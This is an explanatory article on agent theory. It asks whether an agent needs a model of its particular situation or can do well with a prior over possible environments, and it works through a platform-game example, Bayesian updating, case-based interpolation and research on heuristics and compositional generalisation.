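# Whether agents need a model of their situation or can rely on a prior over possible environments

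## Heuristics, priors and models: the terms and an example

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything outside it that turns those actions into new states and observations. Nobody can prepare an agent for every environment it will meet. A household robot ends up in a kitchen its makers never saw, and a game-playing program encounters levels that were not in its training. The agent can then reuse a stored response that worked in similar-looking situations, rely on general expectations about environments of that kind, or work out which environment it is in and choose its actions for that one.

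Several fields bear on when general expectations suffice and when an agent needs a model of its particular situation. They include reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error), Bayesian decision theory, and agent foundations (theoretical work on what agents are and what they must contain). *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis, distinguishes between a generic and a situational model. Ruthenis labelled the essay highly speculative, but its running example illustrates the distinction well.

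### An agent that plays platform games

The agent controls a character that runs and jumps through a level towards a goal on the right. It has trained on many levels, and the rules stay fixed within a level but differ between levels. The character jumps higher in some levels than in others, and in some the jump button also fires a shot. There are enemies to kill, fragile vases to leave intact and spikes that kill the character on contact. The agent can see the spikes as soon as they are on the screen, but it has to jump to find out how high the character can jump.

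A heuristic for this game is a rule such as "when a projectile comes, jump". Ruthenis gives such rules the form "in a situation that looks like this, react like this". Ruthenis's companion essay, *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, represents them as stored pairs of an observation and an action that works well there. The pair doesn't include why jumping helps, so the rule still triggers if the jump button fires a shot in this level and a vase stands in the line of fire.

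A prior over levels is a set of probabilities, for example that 70% of levels have a low jump and 30% a high one, and that in 20% of levels the jump button shoots. A generic model is knowledge of how such levels work and what they are typically like, such as that spikes kill, shots break vases and most jumps are low. This knowledge is not about the particular level on the screen. Ruthenis describes a generic model as "a prior on its environment".

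A situational model describes the agent's present case, for example that the jump in this level clears four tiles, that the jump button also fires a shot, and that a vase stands two tiles to the character's right. From this the agent can derive that jumping now would break the vase and that turning round first would avoid breaking it. Most of the model's contents are still generic, such as the fact that shots break vases, so a situational model is largely a generic one with the details of the present case added. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, similarly divide what an agent must learn into knowledge common to all the tasks in a family and knowledge specific to one task, which the agent gains from a few tries at it.

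### The terms, with their notation

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes $e$ for the environment and $s_t$, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the state, observation and action at time $t$. An environment consists of a rule for what happens next, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, and a rule for what the agent observes. The outcome depends on $e$, but the agent does not necessarily know which $e$ it is in.

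The history is everything the agent has seen and done so far: $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The policy takes the whole history even though the current frame shows the entire level because, as Zhu explains, past transitions help identify the dynamics even when the state is fully visible. For example, the agent can work out the jump height from a history that includes a jump, but not from a single frame.

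The environment class, $\mathcal{E}$, is the set of environments the agent might face, here all the levels the game can produce. Alex Altair, an agent-foundations researcher, calls its members "possible worlds" in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) and warns that the class can be too narrow. If every environment is a maze without loops, and success means getting to the end eventually, then "stay against the left wall" always succeeds, so no experiment on that class could distinguish a sophisticated agent from a wall-follower.

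The prior, $p(e)$, is a probability distribution over the class, held before the agent observes anything in the present environment. The posterior, $p(e \mid h_t)$, is the same distribution after the evidence has come in. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(e \mid h_t) = \frac{p(h_t \mid e)\, p(e)}{\sum_{e'} p(h_t \mid e')\, p(e')}$$

Each environment's updated probability is its prior probability multiplied by how likely the history was in that environment, divided by a total that makes the results add up to one. The probabilities of the agent's actions cancel out because the agent chose them from the history alone, so they carry no further information about $e$.

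In a simple case, there are two possible jump heights, low with prior probability 0.7 and high with prior probability 0.3. The character tries to reach a ledge three tiles up. In a high-jump level the attempt succeeds nine times in ten, failing only when the character mistimes the leap. In a low-jump level it succeeds one time in ten, when there is a hidden foothold. If the character reaches the ledge, multiplying each prior by the chance of success gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the high jump and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the low jump. The posterior probability of a high jump is therefore 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Success on another ledge, with its own independent chance of a foothold, would raise that to about 97%. If the first attempt had failed, the probability would have dropped from 30% to under 5%. One or two jumps remove most of the uncertainty, which is typical of a quantity that directly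 affects the outcome of an action. Other features of an environment take much longer to infer.

A belief state, $b_t$, summarizes the history, keeping everything relevant to predicting the future. Authors use the term for two sorts of uncertainty. Zhu applies it to hidden parts of the state, $p(s_t \mid h_t)$. For example, when an enemy has walked behind a wall, the agent spreads its probability over the places where the enemy could now be. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies it to the unknown rules of the environment. There the belief is the posterior over the transition and reward functions, and the agent acts on a "hyper-state", the physical state paired with the belief. In the platform game with everything in view, the hyper-state after the first successful jump would be the character's position plus "79% high". With an enemy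 behind the wall, the agent needs a joint belief over the state and the environment's rules, $p(s_t, e \mid h_t)$.

Regret is the shortfall of a policy's performance against the best possible, which depends on what the comparison agent knows. Let $V^{\pi}(e)$ be the performance of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. Regret relative to an agent that knows the environment is $\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(e) - V^{\pi}(e)$. Regret relative to an agent that has only the prior is $\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{e}[V^{\pi'}(e)] - \mathbb{E}_{e}[V^{\pi}(e)]$, with both averages over $p(e)$. Suppose an agent spends two seconds on a test jump and finishes in 32 seconds, while a player told the jump height needs 30. The agent's regret is two seconds by the first standard. By the second, it is zero if no policy could do better on average without being told the height. A policy with zero regret by the second standard is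 called Bayes-optimal.

The names are misleading. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines "Bayes regret" as the distance from the true optimal policy, averaged over the prior. This is the informed comparison, so even a Bayes-optimal policy can have positive Bayes regret.

A prior-only policy is chosen from the prior and does not change its behaviour in response to evidence in its history about which environment it faces, whereas an adaptive policy does. A prior-only player still dodges projectiles and walks round visible spikes, because those are reactions to the state. But after failing at the three-tile ledge, it treats the next one exactly as it treated the first.

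### A prior already consists of models

An agent with a prior over possible environments also has models. Each environment $e$ in the class is a complete rule for what follows from what, so an agent that assigns probabilities to these environments holds many models, each with a weight.

Zhu's formula for predicting the next observation averages the predictions of all the environments and states the agent might be in, weighting each by its probability given the history. If the weights stay at the prior, the prediction is generic. For the three-tile ledge, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, a 34% chance of success. That is the correct average over levels, but the true chance is 90% in some levels and 10% in the rest, so the figure is wrong for each one. After one successful jump, the reweighted average is about 74%, and it moves towards 90% as successes accumulate.

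In Altair's working hypothesis about the insides of an agent, the world model similarly "starts out ignorant" about which world it is in and updates as observations arrive. *World model*, a page on the wiki of Altair's group, Dovetail Research, also describes an agent that begins with a class of possible worlds and narrows it by something similar to Bayesian updating. On this account, the prior is the world model before any observations arrive. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent must at some point concentrate its weights on its actual case, or can do well enough with the weights it started with.

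### Three uses of "world model"

The literature on this question is hard to read because "world model" has several meanings. Zhu calls the term ambiguous, and Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, also complains that it is used inconsistently. At least three uses matter here.

In one sense, a world model is a representation of the current state. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) look for a simple function, often a linear one, that recovers a simplified description of the world from a network's internal activity. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network represents the robot's place on a floor plan. They don't require the network to be able to simulate actions, but they do require that the description not be trivially present in the input. For example, if a game printed the jump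 height in a corner of the screen, finding that height inside the network would show little.

Planning needs a model in the second sense. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation $\hat{P}$ of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error, $|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon$, and explicitly distinguishes this from representing only the state. For example, a network may encode that the character is standing under spikes without encoding what a jump would do. Oh divides predictive models into explicit ones, which an agent can run forward to simulate a sequence of steps, and implicit ones, whose predictive regularities are part of a larger network with no separate dynamics function to call.

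The remaining use concerns what an outsider could learn. Someone who sees a policy head for every three-tile ledge, and knows that the policy is good, can infer that the jump is probably high. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how far a uniform prior over environments shrinks once an observer learns which policy is optimal. The paper makes no claim about the form a model takes inside the agent. Richens and colleagues also work from the outside, recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices among goals.

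A program can have a model in one of these senses but not in another. Li and colleagues point out that a program could perfectly predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences. An outsider could reconstruct the rules from these predictions, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

### What an agent can do and what it must contain

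The tic-tac-toe table shows that the main question contains two separate questions. The first is whether a prior-only policy can reach a given level of performance or whether the policy must be adaptive. This is a question about behaviour, and one can answer it without examining the agent's internals. The second is whether an agent that performs well across many levels must contain a situational model, in any of the senses above. *Behavior versus structure*, another page on the Dovetail wiki, compares this distinction with sorting algorithms. Quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list but use different steps to produce it.

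An adaptive policy need not contain a posterior. Altair notes that any policy that performs well could have a table version, which lists each possible history with the action to take. A player following such a table would try for the ledge, fail, and take the long way round from then on, just as a Bayesian player would, but without storing any probabilities. The obstacle is the table's size, since even with only four distinguishable observations per step, the twentieth step alone needs about 1.1 trillion rows. Altair proposes to exclude tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, and hopes that whatever compresses the table will have the structure of an agent.

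John Wentworth, another agent-foundations researcher, sets a stricter requirement in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He wants the world model to be a distinct part of the system that takes in observations and answers queries from a search process, and that interacts with everything else only through that interface. A proof that the system behaves as if it had a world model would not meet this requirement.

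A commenter on the post replied with a planner that has no such part. It starts from some plan, samples a batch of candidate world models, scores each against the modelling objective, adjusts the plan a little for each model in proportion to its score, and repeats with a new batch. The planner never stores a best guess about the world or a distribution over guesses, but the commenter expects the plan to converge on the one an explicit modeller would find, though generally with more computation. The sampled models do exist while the planner uses them, so the example challenges the need for a stored, separate model more than the need for models at all. The commenter conceded that the most efficient version might have to separate modelling from planning, and thought a proof of that would be very interesting.

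The structural question matters in practice because good play on one set of levels does not guarantee good play on others. A table with rows for jumps of two and four tiles has no row for a jump of seven. A player that measures its jump and computes the arc could make the same moves as the table throughout training and still act differently when the jump is seven tiles. The Dovetail page asserts that agent-like structure implies behaviour that generalises. That is a much stronger claim, since a player can have agent-like structure and still use a wrong model.

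## Interpolating between stored responses

A player whose table has rows for jumps of two and four tiles, but not three, could often do well by combining the two rows. In the companion essay on world-modelling, Ruthenis models how far an agent can get by combining stored responses, and when it would do better to work out its situation.

### Acting from a memory of cases

The model works with what Ruthenis calls environment-states, which include both the environment and its current state. One such situation, $x$, might be a level with a high jump, a character at the foot of a ledge and an enemy two tiles away. The value of an action $a$ in that situation is the most the agent could still obtain if it started with $a$ and played perfectly afterwards:

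$$\text{opt}(x,a) = \max_{\pi \text{ starting with } a} \; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \lambda^t\, \mathbb{E}[u(x_t)]$$

Here $u$ is how much the agent values a situation, and $\lambda$ makes later rewards count for less. An action is near-optimal if the agent can still get at least a fraction $r$ of what it could get after the best action. For example, if the agent could still earn 100 points after the best action and $r$ is 0.95, any action that leaves it able to earn at least 95 is near-optimal.

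The central assumption is that similar situations share good actions. Ruthenis treats the probability that a good action in one situation is also good in another as inversely proportional to the distance between them. That can't be exactly right, since the probability would exceed 1 at short distances, but the argument holds as long as the probability falls with distance. The agent's memory holds $M$ cases, each pairing an observation with a near-optimal action. Storage, training time and data all limit $M$. Ruthenis assumes the cases are spread as widely as possible, so that a failure can't be blamed on a badly chosen training set.

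The crudest way to use this memory is to find the stored observation closest to the current one and repeat its action. Some robots trained by imitation seem to work like this. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. Their controller was a diffusion policy, a large neural network that gradually turns random noise into a sequence of movements. When the cup was between training positions, the policy almost exactly replayed one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of interpolating between them. It also replayed a demonstration when the researchers replaced a camera's view with a picture of a cat.

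He and colleagues then built an explicit look-up table, which matched the network's success on familiar cup positions while running about 300 times faster and using under 1% of the memory. An inexact match between pictures does little harm here because the robot keeps taking new pictures and looking up the next movement. But all their robot datasets were small. In a toy problem, a large diffusion network trained on 20 points from a star-shaped curve memorised the points, but with 100,000 points it learned the curve, so the replaying may result from sparse data.

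A more capable agent collects every stored case within some distance of the current observation and derives an action from the whole group. Ruthenis doesn't specify how. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) describes one working method, in which the agent keeps a separate memory for each possible action. Each memory lists the situations in which the agent took that action and the total reward that followed. The agent estimates each action's reward from the $k$ most similar situations in that action's memory, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

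That agent also adds cases from its own experience, which is the next step in Ruthenis's model. Ruthenis notes that this requires writable memory and some way for the agent to judge its own performance. The new cases are especially useful because they come from the agent's current level, so they resemble what it will meet next. The method works best when outcomes are fairly predictable. The episodic agent remembers the best result from each action, which makes it reckless in a noisy game. If the character once reached a three-tile ledge in a low-jump level thanks to a hidden foothold, the agent would keep that jump recorded as a success, even though such jumps fail nine times in ten.

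Even so, stored cases can beat a model when the agent has had too little experience to learn the model accurately. *Model-Free Episodic Control with State Aggregation* (2020) cites earlier work in which episodic control outperformed learning with a noisy model in various settings where data were scarce.

### When nothing stored is close enough

All these methods fail if no stored case resembles the present one. Ruthenis considers an environment where this is normal. Even when the memory is full and its cases are well spread, a random situation almost never has a stored case near enough. Ruthenis proposes dividing the decision between two parts of the agent. One part uses the memory and recent observations to infer a probability distribution over the situations the agent could be in. The other computes a good response to a situation drawn from that distribution. The closer the inferred situation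 is to the real one, the better the agent does, so training would favour more accurate inference. The distribution is a belief state, and once it concentrates on the actual situation, the agent has a situational model.

Ruthenis expresses the condition for needing a model as an inequality:

$$\langle d \rangle > g(r)$$

The left side is the average distance from a random situation to the nearest stored case. The right side is how far away a case can be and still supply an action that keeps the fraction $r$, also averaged over situations.

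Suppose that levels differ only in jump height, scaled from 0 to 1, and that a stored response works on any level whose jump height is within 0.1 of the level it was stored for. With two stored levels, at 0.25 and 0.75, the average distance from a level to the nearest stored one is 0.125, so the agent needs a model. With five stored levels, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every level is within range and the average distance is 0.05.

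With three evenly spaced cases, the average distance is about 0.083. The inequality then implies that the agent can do without a model, even though 40% of levels are more than 0.1 from any stored case. The share of situations within range would be a better test than the average distance. Ruthenis's description of an environment where almost no situation has a close case already suggests this, and Ruthenis considers the formulas too unwieldy to apply as they stand.

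### Counting the cases

Real situations vary in more than one respect. Suppose the right action depends on $d$ features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a stored case is good enough only if it is within 0.1 on every feature. Each stored value covers an interval of width 0.2, so five values cover a feature, and covering every combination takes $5^d$ cases, which is 125 for three features and 9,765,625 for ten. No arrangement can use fewer, because each case covers only $0.2^d$ of the space. With ten features, a million stored cases would cover about a tenth of the possible situations.

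Similar theorems hold for reinforcement learning. In *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, Shah and Xie (2018) analysed an agent that estimates the long-run reward of each action from the nearest situations it has visited. They proved that estimating this reward to within $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{d+2}$ samples, where $d$ is the number of features describing a situation. In *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, Zhao and Lai (2023) found methods that achieve this rate, so the remaining dependence on $d$ comes from the problem rather than the algorithm. At this rate, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data with three features and about 4,096 times as much with ten.

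The agent has far fewer cases to store if each feature affects the right action separately. The time to hold the jump button might be a base time plus one correction for the width of the gap, another for the wind, and so on. The agent can then store five corrections per feature, or 50 for ten features, and add up the ones that apply. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved a statistical version of this. If a smooth function is a sum of one-feature functions, estimates of it can improve with data at the same rate for many features as for one.

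The statisticians Hamers and Kohler give this rate alongside the one for functions with no assumed structure. With $n$ data points, $d$ features and a function that is $p$ times differentiable, the squared error falls as $n^{-2p/(2p+1)}$ for sums and as $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ without assumed structure. For $p = 2$ and ten features, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data for sums and about 3,200 times as much without assumed structure.

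An agent with the 50 entries has never seen most combinations of its ten features, but it responds well to the new ones it constantly meets. Interpolation can therefore handle new combinations, at least while each feature stays within its familiar range, but it fails when features interact. For example, when the jump button also fires a shot, jumping is a mistake if there is a vase on the side the character faces. Neither the character's direction nor the vase's position counts for or against jumping by itself, so adding a separate correction for each can't give the right answer.

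The number of stored entries becomes unmanageable only when many features interact at once. *Additive Interactive Regression Models* (Andrews and Whang, 1990) studies functions that allow some interactions but are more restricted than functions with no structure. If ten features interact only in pairs, there are 45 pairs, and a table of 25 entries for each makes 1,125 entries. Allowing every group of three raises that to 15,000.

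Deep neural networks can go further because they can compactly represent a complicated function if it is built from parts that each have few inputs. *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning theory, calls this property compositional sparsity, but warns that a network may still be unable to learn such a function efficiently from examples. In the vase example, a network could first compute whether a vase is in the line of fire and then apply a simple rule to the result. This goes beyond blending the responses to similar-looking screens, because the network has worked out a fact about its situation.

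Even a single feature can require an enormous number of stored responses. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a problem whose state is one number between 0 and 1, read as a string of binary digits. Each step shifts the string one place to the left, and the agent earns a reward when the leading digit is 1. The agent's only choice is, in effect, whether to flip the digit $H$ places along, where $H$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

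For each action, the graph of how the state changes has at most three straight segments. But the best policy switches between the two actions so often that it has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, about two million for $H = 20$. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy needs exponentially many pieces to get even 92% of the best possible reward. An agent that plans ahead using the rules of the problem doesn't have to store these pieces. In Ruthenis's terms, $g(r)$ is tiny here because states very close together need opposite actions.

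The theorem covers neural networks of fixed depth and moderate width, but not every compact policy. A program that could read the right digit directly would need only one rule, which is to flip the digit if it is 0. Dong and colleagues also point out that an environment's rules can instead be far more complicated than a good policy for it, if much of what happens has no effect on reward.

### What counts as similar

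Ruthenis's model depends on a measure of distance between situations, but Ruthenis acknowledges that it is unclear what the measure should be. One of the essay's examples is a newly created AI with plans for the universe. Shuffling the distant galaxies would be an enormous physical change but would hardly affect the AI's best plan. Replacing its human creators with aliens would be a much smaller physical change but would require a very different plan.

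Researchers have defined distances that would do the job, but computing them takes knowledge that the stored cases were meant to replace. One is the bisimulation metric, which *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives as

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \big\{\, |R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a);\, d\big) \big\}$$

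Two states are close if every action brings a similar immediate reward $R$ in both and leads to similar next states. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The best achievable values of two states differ by at most $d$. But calculating $d$ requires the transition probabilities $P$, and therefore a world model.

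Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat two states as similar when the optimal actions in them match, both immediately and later on. They prove that if an agent copies the action from the nearest state by this measure, it departs from the optimal policy by only a bounded amount, and that the copied policy is optimal when the distance is zero. They acknowledge that the scheme is impractical because calculating the distance requires the optimal policy for the new environment, which is what the agent is trying to find.

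An agent can still learn to approximate the similarity measure from environments it has trained on. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a jumping game with 286 levels, which combine 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights. The character has to jump at a precise distance from the obstacle, and the floor height is irrelevant. They trained networks on 18 levels and tested them on the other 268. When the training levels were spread across the range, a network trained on randomly altered images solved 51% of the new levels, while one that also learned the similarity measure solved 87%. When the training levels were bunched together, so that the test required extrapolation, the figures were 34% and 52%. Much of the failure to interpolate therefore came from poor recognition of which situations were alike.

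### Hidden facts and the need to plan

Even a good measure of similarity between observations can't separate two situations that look identical. A low-jump level and a high-jump level may show the same first screen, and Ruthenis acknowledges that an agent following stored instructions could not tell such cases apart. Matching whole histories instead of single screens would let a failed jump lead to a different stored response, but if each step adds one relevant feature, ten steps of history produce the same 9.8 million cases as before. An agent that inferred the probability of a high jump could replace much of that history with one number.

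Adding cases from experience doesn't solve this by itself. In Ruthenis's version, the agent stores only the actions that worked. A failed jump at a ledge leaves the memory unchanged, so the agent may try it again.

The argument for inferring the situation is weaker when the agent can observe everything relevant. In the ten-feature example, the agent may already know all ten values exactly, in which case better inference would add nothing. It still needs a way to get from those values to an action, and by assumption it has no stored response close enough to use. General rules about what follows from what could be enough to find one. In Ruthenis's model, the part that computes the response would have to apply such rules, but the model doesn't specify how that part works.

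That part might search through possible plans, but Ruthenis concedes that it might also go straight from the situation to the action, as a calculator produces an answer. A player who knows the formula for a jump's arc can work out when to press the button without comparing alternatives. The model therefore gives a reason to expect better inference in environments with hidden facts, but it doesn't show that an agent needs to plan explicitly.

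### The case for simple rules

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that intelligent behaviour depends on detailed internal models. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that AI researchers had studied planning inside tidy, assumed models of the world when they should have been finding out what a working creature needs from its senses. Brooks's mobile robots had no central map. They ran several simple controllers at once, each connecting sensors to movement. For example, one steered away from obstacles and another made the robot wander. When a robot needed a fact about its surroundings, it used its sensors, so it had no stored description that could go out of date. Brooks complained in a later paper that critics often took him to oppose representations of any kind. A historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes this complaint.

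This approach works if the sensors supply the information the robot needs when it acts and the robot can recover from its mistakes. A character with such controllers could dodge every visible spike. But it can't see the jump height, and if the first gap is over a fatal drop, it learns the height too late. Adding a controller that records a failed jump and avoids similar ones would give the character a stored fact about this particular level, which is a small part of a situational model.

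Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make the bolder claim that simple rules can be more accurate than methods that use more information, even when gathering and processing information take no time or effort. One example is take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule checks cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities. Averaged over 20 prediction studies, take-the-best was more accurate than multiple regression and used fewer cues (2.4 against 7.7). On the city problem, it also beat decision trees and nearest-neighbour matching at every sample size tested.

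Their explanation divides prediction error into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the samples a method might have learned from, and variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. A flexible method can have little bias and still predict badly because it fits random noise in its sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to 30 noisy temperature readings generated from a cubic curve. A quadratic predicts better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the latter can match the true curve.

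Take-the-best tends to do well when observations are few and noisy and the cues largely repeat one another. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, it lost to a variant that took account of dependencies between cues, even though take-the-best had no bias there. The ranking of two methods can also reverse as the amount of data grows.

These results give little support to interpolation between stored cases, since take-the-best also outperformed nearest-neighbour matching. Take-the-best needs less data for the same reason as the table with 50 entries: it gives each cue its own fixed role. The results also don't count against every kind of model, because the competing methods were general-purpose statistical ones that had to learn nearly everything from the sample. A player who knows how jumps work except for the jump height has only one number to estimate, so their predictions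 can also have low variance.

The gaze heuristic is harder to reconcile with the view that good action requires a detailed model. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, without estimating the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. The rule works because the fielder can use this one visible angle in place of all those hidden quantities. It fails if the ball has only just left the bat, and the fielder then needs to run so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate.

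Someone with several such rules has to choose the right one. Gigerenzer and Brighton report an experiment on a rule that favours whichever city a person recognises. When asked which of two Swiss cities had more people, 89% of participants relied on recognition. Only 54% did when asked about distance from the centre of Switzerland, for which recognition is almost useless. Many participants evidently knew which kind of question the rule suited. That knowledge is generic, and they could have it without knowing much about either city.

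## Practising on a generic model of the environment

Someone who knows how platform games work can often tell what a new ability is good for before trying it. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* places this kind of mental practice between full planning and trial and error. An agent that practises this way has a model of its environment, but the model can be generic.

### From fixed rules to planning

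Ruthenis's essay describes how a game-playing network might develop as its training levels become more varied. At first it has only fixed heuristics, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. When jump height starts to vary between levels, the network learns to test its jump at the start and adjust its movement rules to the result. Ruthenis calls this "trivial meta-learning" because the agent already knows what can vary and how to respond. Jump height is a single number, and a fixed formula can turn it into the right take-off distance. The network only needs a way to carry that number from one step to the next.

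Later levels combine abilities, for example by making the jump button fire a shot as well. The agent can memorise an adjustment for each combination while there are few. Once there are too many to memorise, it has to change its rules in ways it never learned during training. Ruthenis argues that it then needs an internal goal, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a change was an improvement. The agent tries the new ability, sees what happens and alters its rules, which Ruthenis calls "live-fire re-training". It does this without planning, and may break a vase or die in the process.

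Trying the ability in imagination first, which Ruthenis calls "virtual re-training", would be safer. To do this, the agent has to represent spikes and vases and what jumping and shooting do to them. That representation might grow into a whole imaginary level, which the agent plays, changing its own rules when it fails. If the network's weights no longer change, it can pass a summary of the new rules to its own later steps. The imaginary level can be a typical one rather than a copy of the one on the screen, since the aim is to find rules that work well in general.

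The model becomes more specific when levels contain different mixtures of simple elements. The agent has to change its model during play to match what it finds. Ruthenis thinks this requires a set of basic concepts that the agent can add to or remove from the model. The agent also needs a way to treat a composite, such as an enemy hiding in a vase, as one object with a few relevant properties. As environments become more varied, the model eventually describes the agent's immediate surroundings.

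At that point the agent can plan by proposing a sequence of actions, running it on the model, and trying another if the result is poor. In Ruthenis's account, a generic model improves rules for levels in general, while a situational model helps the agent choose actions for the current level. Ruthenis expects planning to matter most where a small change in the actions has a large effect on the outcome.

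Nobody has observed a network going through these stages, and Ruthenis calls the story "necessarily completely wrong in every way", offering it only as an aid to intuition. But three of its claims can be assessed separately from the order of events: that combining heuristics in new ways takes at least a rudimentary world model, that this model can be just a prior over environments, and that a fixed prior stops being enough once the environment's elements combine in too many ways.

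### Jumping and shooting with one button

Suppose the agent has always had separate buttons for jumping and shooting. It shoots at enemies but not at vases, and it jumps to reach platforms but never under a spiked ceiling. In a new level, a test press shows that one button now does both. If an enemy is ahead and the sky above is open, the agent can press it. Under spikes, it has to walk into the open before attacking. If there is a platform overhead and a vase in front, it should turn round before jumping so that it shoots away from the vase, even though neither its jumping rule nor its shooting rule involves turning.

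An agent that has stored the values of actions can sometimes discover this without a model of the new controls. Say that reaching the platform earns 100 points, breaking a vase loses 20, and turning round loses 1 because it takes time. Pressing the button now is worth 100 − 20 = 80. The stored value of turning round is 100 − 1 = 99, because under the old controls the character could turn and then jump. The agent therefore turns, finds no vase on that side, and jumps.

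If there is now a vase on each side, the best choice is to break one and take the 80 points. But the stored value of turning is still 99, because it is based on the character being able to jump without shooting. The agent turns, faces the same choice in the other direction, and turns again, indefinitely. To escape, it has to predict what turning will lead to under the new controls, and predicting the effects of its actions in this way is a rudimentary world model.

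Memorising the right adjustments would also work if there were only a few unusual buttons. But if there are six commands, and each has either no side effect or one of five, such as shooting or starting a fire, there are $6^6 = 46{,}656$ possible control schemes. Memorising a separate correction for each of the 30 pairings of a command with a side effect wouldn't be enough, because the commands interact. For example, turning to spare a vase is a bad idea if turning starts a fire.

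A model can be much smaller. With ten kinds of object, it needs six facts about how the commands move the character and 50 about what each side effect does to each kind of object. With eight commands and seven side effects, the model would need only 78 facts, while there would be nearly 16.8 million schemes. An agent that trained on a million levels would have met at most 6% of those schemes.

Under some conditions, an agent can combine what it has learned without a separate model. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that an agent can combine learned goals using AND, OR and NOT, and obtain the best policy for the new goal without further training. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that two stored value functions are enough, however many goals there are. The agent learns the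 first with every goal earning the higher reward, and the second with every goal earning the lower reward. For a new task, it looks up the wanted goals in the first and the unwanted goals in the second.

This method assumes that every task has the same rules and that actions have predictable results. A button that starts shooting changes the rules, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The method can also fail when results depend on chance. For example, a slippery passage might lead to door A or door B with equal probability, while longer paths lead reliably to each. An agent that has to reach a particular door should take the longer path. If either door will do, the passage is better, but its stored values for reaching A and for reaching B are both low. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof point out that, in the worst case, every set of acceptable goals needs its own policy. With 20 goals, that would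 be over a million policies.

Networks might also learn to combine elements just by seeing many examples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this for image recognition. Accuracy dropped by between 27% and 95% on combinations missing from the training data. Adding more examples of the same combinations wasn't enough to fix this, but adding a greater variety of combinations helped. The paper also proves that two combinations per concept value can be enough for perfect generalisation if the concepts contribute separately and additively to the network's representation. With 20 shapes and 20 colours, that would be 40 of the 400 possible combinations.

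These results show that an agent doesn't always need a model to combine what it knows. Ruthenis's claim remains plausible where rules change and elements interact, provided that the model can be implicit. An implicit model could be enough for an agent to use the new button correctly, but not to practise in imagination.

### What success reveals about the environment

Ruthenis also argues that training pushes agents towards such models from the start. Ruthenis represents the environment as a network of quantities that affect one another. If the agent directly sets the quantity that determines its reward, one fixed action is enough. If its action affects that quantity through a chain of others, the best action depends on everything that will affect the chain. For example, the agent might fire a shot that kills an enemy, whose death opens a door. The right moment to fire depends on how the enemy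 moves and whether a wall is about to slide between them.

The agent initially knows none of this. It tries some heuristics, and the learning process has to assign credit for a success among them. Ruthenis observes that any method of assigning credit must connect observations and actions with the reward, and those connections reflect how the environment works. So even an agent that guesses blindly is learning something about its environment, if only implicitly.

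That is a weak kind of world model, because a success-or-failure signal carries at most one bit. The agent may retain only the rule "shoot enemies", which doesn't record whether the reward came from the enemy's death or from the open door.

Ruthenis concludes that an agent will tend to learn every regularity it can if it doesn't know what determines its reward. A commenter replied that this applies mainly when the agent can't tell in advance which information it will need. If it always needs the same fact, it can ignore everything else. Levels whose rules vary unpredictably give it more reason to learn broadly.

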